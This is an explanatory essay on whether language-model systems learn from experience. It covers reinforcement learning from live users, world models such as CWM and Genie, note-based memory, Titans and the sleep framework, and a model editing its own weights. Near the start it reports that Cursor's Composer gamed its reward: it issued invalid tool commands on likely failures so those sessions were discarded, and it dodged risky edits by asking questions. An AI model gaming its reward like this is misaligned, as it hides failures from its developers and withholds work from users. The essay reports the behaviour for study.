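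Unlike training in a simulated environment, this training includes real users. Cursor can copy a programmer's computer well enough, but not the person who gives the instructions and decides whether to keep the result. In a comparison with live users, the training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and reduced response times by 10.3%. The first two gains are small and were measured by the company itself, but they reflect what happened to the work after the model delivered it. This is close to Silver and Sutton's example of the cake-eater.

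Reward hacking continued even when rewards came from real users. Cursor at first discarded any session in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Both tricks exploited Cursor's rules for scoring behaviour, so a reward taken from real use still depends on what someone chooses to measure.

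Composer does not have an individual stream of experience either, because Cursor pools many users' reactions into one model and gives everyone the same update. The weights stay fixed between updates. Most sessions are short, so feedback usually arrives within an hour of the edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours at a time, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. They are adapting the training to such cases and exploring versions that learn from a single organisation.

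## Do language-model systems now learn world models?

Reinforcement learning changes a model after its actions have succeeded or failed, whereas a world model helps an agent decide what to do before it acts. A world model computes p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ of an environment given its current state s and a possible action a. The environment can be a kitchen, a chessboard or a running computer program. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), a post on Google's blog, uses much the same definition.

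### Planning with a world model

Suppose a warehouse robot at a junction has to reach a shelf and can turn left or right. Its world model makes these predictions:

| Action | Predicted outcome | Probability | Time to reach the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The aisle is clear | 0.9 | 40 seconds |
| Turn left | A pallet blocks the aisle and the robot has to go round | 0.1 | 200 seconds |
| Turn right | The aisle is clear | 1.0 | 55 seconds |

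Turning left takes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 200 = 56 seconds on average and turning right takes 55, so the robot turns right, having compared the two actions without trying either. But if the real chance of a pallet is 5% rather than 10%, turning left takes only 48 seconds on average, and a small error in the world model has led to the wrong choice.

Errors compound in longer plans because the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. The model also has to allow for more than one future, as with the pallet. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), an article for the French data-protection authority, explains that LeCun's design does this by giving the world model extra inputs called latent variables. Changing them produces different possible futures for the same action.

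An agent can also train inside a world model. Training in the simulated environment adjusts its weights, and it later acts in the real environment without consulting the simulator. *SIMA 2* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, traces this use to Sutton's work in 1990. A simulator used only for training does not meet LeCun's requirement that a planner consult the world model before acting, but it fits an idea Sutton has held for decades.

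In language-model systems, "world model" can mean an internal map that forms while a network learns to predict text, a language model trained to predict the results of actions, or a separate simulator in which a language-model agent acts. Some people also apply the term to video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Chatellier excludes these because their clips are fixed, and a user cannot find out what would have happened after a different action.

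### Maps inside next-token predictors

In 2022, before Patel argued to Sutton that text prediction builds a world model, researchers tested a small version of the idea with the board game Othello. They trained an early GPT-style network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. The network's internal activity came to represent the board, and the network used this representation to play, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer.

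The researchers found the board with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers. They also edited those numbers as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The second test matters more because a probe might pick up information that the network never uses.

Othello is an easy case, since the list of moves determines the board exactly. The results were much worse in a later study that used driving directions in New York City. Transformer reports that the networks predicted turn-by-turn directions almost perfectly, yet their internal picture of the city was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible features.

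A network can predict the next turn well on ordinary routes by learning which turns usually follow which. It needs a correct map only when something unusual happens, such as a street closing. Planning depends on these unusual cases, because a planner has to evaluate actions that may never have appeared in the training data. High accuracy at next-token prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model would be useful for planning.

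Keyon Vafa, who had worked on the New York study, and his colleagues found a similar gap in physics (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths well. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The network had learned regularities in the paths without learning the simple rule that produced them.

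In a more practical test of much larger models, Google DeepMind's SIMA team had ordinary Gemini models, Google's main language models, carry out tasks in ten games and other virtual environments using a keyboard and mouse. Even after considerable work on the prompts, the small Flash-Lite model succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%. *SIMA 2* concludes that pretraining on language and images does not by itself produce competent action.

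Gemini could have a model of the world and still get these scores, just as a person who understands driving may crash on a first attempt. The team fine-tuned Flash-Lite on gameplay from games other than Minecraft, then tested it on Minecraft. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, and the team credits part of this to what Gemini already knew about Minecraft. Gemini had apparently learned useful things about the game in pretraining but could not act on them without practice.

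Where internal maps exist, they are at the deepest level of absorption, because they form during pretraining and nobody could remove them as a separate module. They do not meet LeCun's requirement, because the network produces a likely continuation and does not compare the outcomes of several actions. A reasoning model comes somewhat closer when it writes out what each option would lead to and then picks one. However, the usual training with verifiable rewards scores only the final answer, so it does not penalize a wrong prediction along the way if that answer is right.

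### Training a language model on what code does

Meta trained a language model directly on such intermediate predictions. *CWM* (2025), by the CodeGen team at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, describes the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. The team argues that programming requires understanding what code does when it runs, but ordinary pretraining mostly teaches a model what code looks like.

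Its main source of data is the execution trace, a record of a program's variables after each line has run. The state is the set of variables, and the action is the next line of Python. In one of the team's examples, a line adds y × i to y. If y and i are both 1, the line changes y to 2. On the next pass through the loop, i is 2, and the same line changes y to 6. Running the program produces the correct next state, so nobody has to label the data. The team recorded traces of more than 120 million functions.

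The second source is 3 million sessions in which existing language models worked as software agents in copies of real projects. In some sessions the agent tried to fix a bug that people had reported, and in others it tried to fix code that the team had deliberately broken, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. The team kept the failed attempts because failed commands also show how the environment behaves. The team trained CWM to predict both the agent's commands and the environment's responses, but skipped half of the responses at random because they were repetitive.

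CWM's training began with 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining. The next 5 trillion tokens included the traces and agent sessions, which made up 30% of the data in that stage. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed. The team argues that an agent that learns how its environment responds before reinforcement learning can devote that later stage to learning which actions earn rewards.

To find out what each kind of data contributed, the team pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued training four versions of it on different data mixtures for another trillion tokens. The team fine-tuned each version without RL and tested it on real software bugs.

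| Data added, cumulatively | Correct predictions of a program's output | Real software bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Records of proposed code changes | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on traces made the model far better at predicting a program's output but no better at fixing bugs, so in this test a more accurate world model did not produce a more capable agent. Training on agent sessions did help with bugs, but the comparison does not show why. The sessions contain the environment's responses, which show what each command does, and also the commands themselves, which other language models wrote and CWM may have learned to imitate. Training one version on the commands alone would separate the two explanations.

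When the full-sized CWM simulated short Python functions from the CruxEval benchmark, it predicted 96.9% of the intermediate states exactly and got the final output right 88% of the time. When it reasoned in ordinary language instead, it got 94.3% of outputs right but used more than twice as many tokens. On a test of whether a program will ever stop running, CWM and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model of the same size, both scored about 94% with reasoning. Learning to simulate code therefore gave CWM a clear advantage mainly on tasks close to its training data.

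CWM does not use its predictions to choose actions in the way LeCun wants. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it fixed 53.9% with a single attempt at each bug and 65.8% in its best result. To get the higher score, the system generated 16 candidate repairs and 40 new tests for each bug, ran the tests, and submitted the repair that passed the most. It therefore chose repairs using real test results rather than its own predictions. *CWM* leaves planning with the model to future work, and compares such models today to language models before researchers discovered chain-of-thought prompting.

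Software developers may have little reason to fill this gap. LeCun wants agents to plan in a learned model because real trials are slow and dangerous, but a coding agent can copy a project into a container, try something and delete the copy if it fails. Running the code takes little time and shows what it actually does. Prediction should be more useful when an action, such as deleting a customer's data or moving a robot arm near a person, is expensive or hard to undo.

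World modelling is central to CWM's training, but Meta released the weights under a noncommercial licence and says the model is unsuitable for production. CWM is therefore a research demonstration, the shallowest level of absorption. Its use of agent sessions as training data may have spread further, since the team notes that other recent models also train on them, mostly at a smaller scale and later in training.

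### Language models as simulators

A developer can also use a language model as a simulator without training it to be one, by describing a situation and an action and asking what would happen next. WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that researchers at Ohio State University introduced in 2024, works this way. For each link or button the agent might click, a language model describes the page that would probably follow. The model then scores the predicted pages against the user's goal, and the agent takes the action with the best score.

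WebDreamer is a research prototype built around an existing language model. It has the basic structure that LeCun asks for, with a predictor and a planner that uses the predictions to choose actions. But it predicts in words rather than in the abstract representations he wants, and its original version relied on what the language model had learned in ordinary training.

The method is also slow. An agent that considers five actions at each step and looks four steps ahead needs 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 predictions, which would take 26 minutes per decision at two seconds each. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an alternative in which the language model writes a program that simulates the environment. The planner can then run this program as often as needed without calling the language model again. The survey calls such a program a "code world model", the same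 name as Meta's CWM, which is a neural network that predicts what programs do.

The program's first draft may be wrong, so one approach tests it against recorded experience and revises it. Each record contains a state, an action and the state that followed, and the program passes if it produces the same next state. The language model can add new lines to a draft, rewrite it to pass more tests, or fix errors that stop it from running. A search procedure keeps track of the drafts and selects which to develop further.

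Another system, WorldCoder, collects experience as it acts. When several programs might be right, it favours those in which a planner can find a route to a reward. The agent then tries that route and either obtains the reward or learns that the program was wrong. This comes close to Sutton's test that a prediction should change when the outcome contradicts it, although WorldCoder changes the program rather than the language model's weights.

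These systems do use predictions to choose actions. They also resemble the hybrid that Marcus recommends, because a neural network writes the rules and an ordinary program applies them exactly. LeCun's preferred way of planning, which follows gradients, would not generally work with them because most programs are not differentiable, so the planner has to search among actions instead. Writing the rules as a program suits environments whose rules fit in a program of reasonable length, such as a board game, but would be much harder for a busy kitchen.

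### Genie 3 and SIMA 2

For environments like a kitchen, Google DeepMind trains a separate network to generate what a person or agent would see. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that turns a text prompt into a scene users can move around in. The model generates 24 frames a second, each based on the earlier frames, the world description and the user's latest action. If a user turns away from a building and comes back after a minute, the model has to generate the same building again, about 1,440 frames later.

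Game engines and some other methods keep a scene consistent by storing a three-dimensional map of it. Genie 3 has no such map, and its consistency emerged from training. Its scenes stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute. The range of actions is narrow, several characters in one scene do not interact reliably, and written text is often illegible unless the prompt supplies it.

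Google DeepMind placed its agent SIMA 2 in these scenes. The team made SIMA 2 by training Gemini Flash-Lite further, first mostly on recordings of people playing video games, and then with RL on tasks that a program could check. It receives video frames and an instruction, and writes text that other software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or talk to the user. It gets no hidden information from the game, so it has to work from the screen as a human player does.

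In the environments it had trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. The additional training weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original model on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on a set of difficult science questions. The team calls these reductions modest.

The team then let SIMA 2 practise inside Genie 3. One round of practice works as follows:

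1. Genie 3 generates a scene, such as a candy store, and the agent receives a task, such as finding a lollipop.
2. SIMA 2 chooses an action from what it sees, and Genie 3 generates the frames that follow.
3. When the attempt is over, another Gemini model watches the recording and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process.

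The practice scenes were urban and the test scenes were natural, and most of the tasks involved navigating to something. After practice, SIMA 2's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the natural ones, which suggests that the agent learned something more general than the layout of particular streets. *SIMA 2* calls this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

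Learned models supplied almost everything in this experiment. Genie 3 generated the consequences of each action, and Gemini judged whether the action had succeeded. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that Gemini's scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings, but a learned judge is open to reward hacking, as reward models for text were. Its scores are also very different from the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton want, because no signal from the real world enters the loop.

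In ASKA, a commercial Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on, the original agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them by Gemini's scoring. In a further run, Gemini also invented the tasks. The resulting agent, following instructions from researchers, built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 had not managed. The game's own software determined what happened, so the improvement did not depend on a simulator's mistakes. The experiment shows that practice with Gemini as judge can work, but it is weaker evidence about practice inside Genie.

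Genie 3 supplies training data for SIMA 2, which is Sutton's older use of a world model. SIMA 2 does not plan with Genie 3, because it never uses the simulator to compare where two different actions would lead before taking one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 is "not aware of the agent's goal". This is normal for a world model, since in LeCun's design too a separate module computes the cost. The pairing of SIMA 2 and Genie 3 lacks a planner that connects the two.

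On the public evidence, this pairing is also at the shallowest level of absorption. SIMA 2 went to a small group of academics and game developers as a research preview. Google opened Genie 3 to some paying American subscribers in January 2026, with a limit of 60 seconds per scene. Those subscribers use it to explore worlds themselves, and Gemini works as a product without it.

### What Google, Meta and OpenAI have done since

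Meta has also moved towards generated worlds. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta hired Tim Brooks to build multimodal generative models. Brooks had led Google DeepMind's work on simulating the world and had earlier worked on Sora. LeCun's research at Meta, which led to the video model V-JEPA 2, took a different approach and belongs with the critics' systems. OpenAI's best-known related work is Sora, which is not a world model by Chatellier's criterion. Either company may be training simulators that it has not described.

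Google has gone furthest in public. On 27 October 2026 it announced Genie 4, which generates sound and dialogue and lets users add people or objects to a running scene by typing. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* says that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. The Austrian report *Genie 4*, from news.at, says that Google DeepMind gives no maximum length and claims consistency only over short sessions. Whether two minutes is double Genie 3's limit depends on the measure, because Google DeepMind had claimed a few minutes of consistency for Genie 3 but only about one minute of visual memory.

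Genie 4 has closer ties to language models than Genie 3 had. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, Google tested Genie 4 in a robotics experiment with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model. Gemini broke a task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them in real time, so developers could rehearse a robot's task before trying it in the real world. news.at reports that the Gemini-based agent watches the simulated frames and checks its progress towards the goal.

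This is the closest that a major laboratory's language model has publicly come to LeCun's planner. A language model proposes actions, a learned simulator predicts what they would look like, and the language model examines the result before a robot moves. To fully meet LeCun's requirement, the system would need to simulate several plans, compare the predicted results and carry out the best one, but the press accounts describe it rehearsing a single plan. Genie 4 also generates full images and sound, whereas LeCun wants predictions that leave out unpredictable detail. The experiment is research, and Genie 4 is so far open only to selected testers.

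How useful such rehearsals are depends on whether the simulator gets the consequences right. Transformer reports that World Labs, a rival company, said that Genie 3 and a simulator of its own both show "what a viewer would see, not what is". TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without any grasp of physics, and that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may learn to solve problems that exist only in the simulation.

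A simulator can be useful without being right about everything. An agent learning to find its way through a building needs the walls to stay in place but can tolerate odd reflections in the windows. A robot learning to pick up a glass needs accurate weight and friction, which a picture may not reveal. Google DeepMind says that objects in Genie 4 can change over longer sessions and that complex physics remains a research problem. Even in the more generous reports, a scene stays consistent for two minutes, which is shorter than the warehouse robot's 200-second detour.

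## Can language-model systems now remember and keep learning?

Many products built on language models now carry information from one session to the next. Nearly all of them save text and later put it back into the model's input, without changing the model's weights. Some research networks contain a small memory module whose weights change as the network reads. Other projects change a model's main weights after its release.

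*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, separates these cases using notation in which θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the surrounding software has stored, and e is new experience. Learning is an update U that turns θ and s into new versions. For a frozen model, U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), so only the stored material changes. This counts as continual learning under the benchmark, and would also count under the broad definition in Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay. Sutton's later, stricter standard requires θ to change too.

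### Why Sutton and Javed want the weights to change

Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so a developer cannot choose it before release. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton said he cared what his hosts were thinking because they had talked about investing that day, and that he could not learn their thoughts from any synthetic data.

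A host suggested to Javed that a model's weights could hold the skills everyone needs and its context could hold whatever is personal. Javed replied with the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something their brains had relied on for decades.

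The obvious remedy is to continue gradient training after release, one conversation at a time, but Javed said that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it already knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and with w₁ = w₂ = 1 it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). A new example says that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The network answers 1, so training raises w₁ to 3, while w₂ stays at 1 because it is multiplied by 0 in the new example. The network now gets the new example right but answers 4 to the old one. Training on both examples together would find the weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which get both right.

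Each weight in a language model contributes to many skills, so the same thing happens on a larger scale. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples with new ones, as in the two-weight case. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The third group adds capacity for new skills and leaves the old weights alone.

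Some forgetting may be easier to prevent than this suggests. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of models in turn to find where the damage occurs. Much of it was in the output embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to score each possible next token) of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. A small change to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion parameters. The change works only during training, and repairing the affected embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%.

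A network that trains for a very long time can also lose plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning anything new. Sutton argues that this happens because a network gets random weights only at the start, and training gradually uses up their variety. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary gradient training then tests which are useful. He also wants the system to learn a separate step size for each weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights and leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

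Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed have not yet shown a cure in a large language model. They hope to combine these methods successfully over the next couple of years.

### Notes that the model reads again

In the simplest kind of memory, software saves text and later adds whatever seems relevant to the model's context. The memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, using saved facts or earlier chats. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends this method for recent facts, user preferences and the state of a task, because they change much faster than a model's general abilities.

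Agents need lasting memory more than chatbots do, because their work builds up over many sessions. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), a workshop for developers, shows how to add it, so that an agent can write notes to files and read them the next time it runs.

In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming", which tidies these notes without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and improves its stored memories. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process can read up to 100 past sessions along with the existing notes. It then writes a new set of notes without the duplicates and outdated entries, and keeps the originals in case the new ones are worse.

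Anthropic studied how well models use such notes by having them play the video game Pokémon Red, according to Qubit's Hungarian-language article *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). Each model had a folder it could write in freely. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with almost a million characters and won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. Its notes went out of date quickly, and at one point it spent 17 consecutive steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had written ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had made for itself, but not things it could read off the screen, such as its money. Fable 5 is also a stronger model in other ways, so better notes may account for only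 part of its lead.

A second experiment tests the effect of correcting a note. The player has to cross a cave system from west to east, and a building near the western entrance is a landmark. Claude had noted that the building was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder. The process compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the mistake. With the new note, Claude reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single case chosen by the company that sells the feature, but it shows that a frozen model can get past a repeated failure when only its notes change.

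Storing facts in notes also has practical advantages over updating a model's weights. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of models that learn from users' claims, calls retrieval the safer default for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be deleted. A company can delete a fact from a file much more easily than from billions of weights.

Skills are harder to write down than facts. A note can tell an agent which side of a mountain a building is on, but a page of notes would not have taught Javed's patients to walk. The model must also find the right note at the right time and have room for it in its context. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the optimists' reply that contexts may become long enough to hold everything an employee sees in the first six months of a job. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens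 a day would accumulate about 12.5 million in 125 working days, roughly twelve times the million-token contexts that Xiaomi uses. If contexts keep growing and models learn to use all of that material well, developers would have much less need to change the weights.

Stored notes are at the middle level of absorption because developers have added them to widely used products, but the models work without them. The notes meet the looser of Sutton's two standards for learning but cannot meet the stricter one, however much they improve.

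### A memory module that learns while it reads

Google's Titans, introduced at the end of 2024, puts the memory inside the model, as a small neural network that keeps learning after the rest of the model has finished training. As the model reads, it turns each piece of text into a key and a value, both lists of numbers, and the memory learns to produce the value when given the key.

For each new pair, the memory recalls a value and measures its error, ℓ = (M(k) − v)². It then changes its weights in two steps:

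- S ← βS − η·∂ℓ/∂M
- M ← (1 − α)M + S

The slope ∂ℓ/∂M measures how surprising the new pair is, and η sets how much the memory changes in response. The term βS is momentum, which carries over part of the previous change. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Titans And MIRAS* explains that momentum helps the memory record details that follow a surprising event, even if they are not surprising themselves. The term α makes old contents fade to make room for new ones.

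In a simple example of one update, the memory has a single weight, M = 0.5, and recalls a value by multiplying the key by this weight. The new pair has a key of 2 and a value of 3. The memory recalls 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the error is (1 − 3)² = 4 and its slope with respect to M is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. If η is 0.05, the surprise contributes +0.4. If the previous change was 0.2 and β is 0.5, momentum adds 0.1, so S becomes 0.5. If α is 0.1, the old weight fades to 0.45. The new weight is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the memory now recalls 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, which is closer to 3.

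In Titans, α and β depend on the input, and the model learns how to set them during ordinary training, according to *Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts the design for reinforcement learning. Training therefore teaches the model both facts and a way of storing new facts. Javed similarly says that a network should learn how to learn from the beginning.

*Titan-Llama* (2026) describes adding such modules to the first four layers of an existing one-billion-parameter Llama model. The original weights stayed frozen while the new modules trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and this improved the model's recall and reasoning over long texts. The result suggests that developers can add this kind of memory to an existing model without training a new one from scratch, although Javed was talking about changing the whole network.

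The module's updated weights last only for the text the model is reading, unless the software saves them. If they aren't saved, the module acts as a compressed extension of the context, and the next conversation starts with the memory as it was at release.

In 2025, Google researchers presented Nested Learning, an attempt to make such memories last longer. They regard a standard transformer as a memory system with two extreme speeds. Its attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing when the context ends, while its other layers keep what they learned in pretraining but never change again. Their Hope model adds a chain of blocks with speeds in between. Each block collects its gradients over a set number of steps and then applies them all at once. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, so the faster block can take in recent information without immediately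 disturbing the slower one.

The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports that Hope, tested at sizes between 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, beat a standard transformer and several newer designs by only a small margin. Gabe Goodhart, who leads IBM's work on open AI architecture, told IBM's magazine that the results do not solve forgetting, although making updates at several speeds seems to reduce it. Google's researchers agree that Hope postpones the problem, because new and old knowledge still compete for the same weights.

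### Training on text the model writes itself

SEAL, which researchers at MIT introduced in June 2025, makes lasting changes to a model's weights by having the model write its own training data. The model receives a passage and writes new text based on it. The system then fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text and tests the copy on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. If fine-tuning improved the copy's answers, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write that kind of text again.

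SEAL saves computation by using a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights. A correction made by multiplying two thin matrices of width 16 needs about 131,000, less than 1% as many. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small models that learn from user feedback, cites evidence that such adapters learn less than full fine-tuning but also forget less.

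Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, combined SEAL with Hope. Google presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026 as the sleep framework. While the model is "awake", it takes in new information through its fast blocks. From time to time it stops taking input and goes through two stages, which work as follows:

1. The system calculates the next update for a fast block but does not apply it yet, because the update would overwrite recent memories.
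2. It activates a dormant expert, a small low-rank set of weights, in the next slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update serves as a teacher and generates text. The student is the same model with the update applied and the new expert added. Training changes only the expert, until the student predicts and writes text much as the teacher does.
4. The system applies the update to the fast block and clears out any experts that earlier rounds had added there.
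5. In the dreaming stage, the model writes practice text with a randomly chosen expert mixed in, so that unrelated areas of knowledge combine. The system selects the most useful samples by their gradients, trains copies of the model on them, and rewards the samples that led to better results.

Anthropic uses "dreaming" to mean rewriting files of notes, but here it means training the network's weights. The first four steps address forgetting by adding new capacity, and the teacher's text is a form of replay. Adding capacity would be like giving the two-weight network a third weight for the new example.

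One of the tests measured whether a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see. Behrouz and colleagues ran it with a single passage and with 200.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without self-written data | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
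| Sleep framework, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on text the model writes itself, which SEAL already did. The rest of the sleep framework adds two or three points. Training on the original passages alone hardly helps, which shows how hard it is to store a fact in a model's weights in a form the model can use.

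In another test, closer to continual learning, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining data, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of its gains, and ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget at least one of the languages. With three stages of consolidation, the sleep framework did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. This is a good result, but it covers a sequence of only two tasks, and Sutton wants systems that keep learning for years.

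The method also did well at finding facts in texts of up to ten million tokens, but unlike the larger models it was compared with, such as GPT-4, it had been fine-tuned for that benchmark. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 73.8% to 79.2%, while reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 76.4%. On the 2025 problems, the gain was less than one percentage point.

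The models in these experiments had between one and eight billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the framework works at the size of a frontier model. It also needs a supply of dormant experts. The system can reuse space in the faster blocks, but memories in the slowest block have no slower block to move to, so a model that kept learning long enough would presumably run out of room. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* adds that Google describes a fixed architecture with training rules set by people, and treats the framework as not yet shipped. The framework remains at the shallowest level of absorption, along with Titans, Hope and SEAL.

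### Deciding what deserves to be learned

A model that keeps learning from its users also has to avoid learning falsehoods. Titans stores whatever is surprising, but a false claim can be as surprising as a true one. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* studies assistants that absorb new facts from their users, for example in a university or a public office, and recommends never using surprise alone to choose what to learn. In its design, the system checks claims against evidence before they change the weights. Even with this check, the model scored three to four percentage points lower on facts that should have stayed the same after it learned new ones.

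Notes have the same problem, since a false document misleads a model just as a false training example does. But a mistake in a file is easier to find, as Claude's misplaced building shows. Nobody can find a mistake in the weights by reading them, and it can affect any later answer.

### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint by Fan, He and colleagues, described a model that changed its own weights without gradient training. The study used Qwen3.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In each session the model received its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a workspace for running Python code. It could write code that changed the weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times to test the effect. The workspace blocked gradient calculations and training algorithms, so every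 change had to come from code the model wrote.

In the main experiment, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, went through eight sessions. Before the model submitted an edit, a separate program tested the edit on practice problems the model could not see. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions and submitted them in three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that the third edit's gain of 0.5 points was not statistically significant.

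The best edit simply added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of a certain type. In these layers, the setting affects how quickly a running summary of the earlier text fades. The unedited model often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, and in one case it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The edited model finished more of its answers, which seems to account for most of the gain. Nothing in the results suggests that it learned new mathematics.

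A second experiment tested whether the model could find a fault in its own weights. Fan and colleagues used random noise to overwrite eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model, which then solved none of the test problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one, found a matrix with a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model had also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and repairing only the damaged one would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

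Smaller models in the same family could not do any of this. The two-billion-parameter model made no edit. The four- and nine-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights and stopped working, and the nine-billion model submitted its edit anyway. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, but they tested only one family, and only one of its sizes succeeded.

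The Rio Times, which produced its article with an automated newsroom, had found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after the preprint appeared. It also points out that the gains do not accumulate, because every session restarted from the original weights. The preprint's title is accurate, but the preprint describes something closer to eight separate repair attempts than to lifelong learning.

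The experiment shares something with Sutton's plans. He thinks gradients are too slow on their own, and that a learning system should also generate new parts and test which ones help. Fan and colleagues' model proposed and tested changes, but in a special session with an answer key and a handful of trials. Sutton wants this process to run inside the network all the time, on whatever the system meets in its work.

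### Does any released model learn from use?

There is no public evidence that any frontier model changes its weights in response to its users. Google Research's *The sleep framework* said in October 2026 that large language models "remain largely static" once deployed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. A closed laboratory could be doing more than it has announced, but none of the large laboratories advertises weight changes from individual use, even though they would be a selling point.

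Cursor regularly updates its models from live use, which makes them the clearest exception among products. Javed counts them as examples of continual learning but calls the pooled updates inefficient. He wants to teach his own version of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn.

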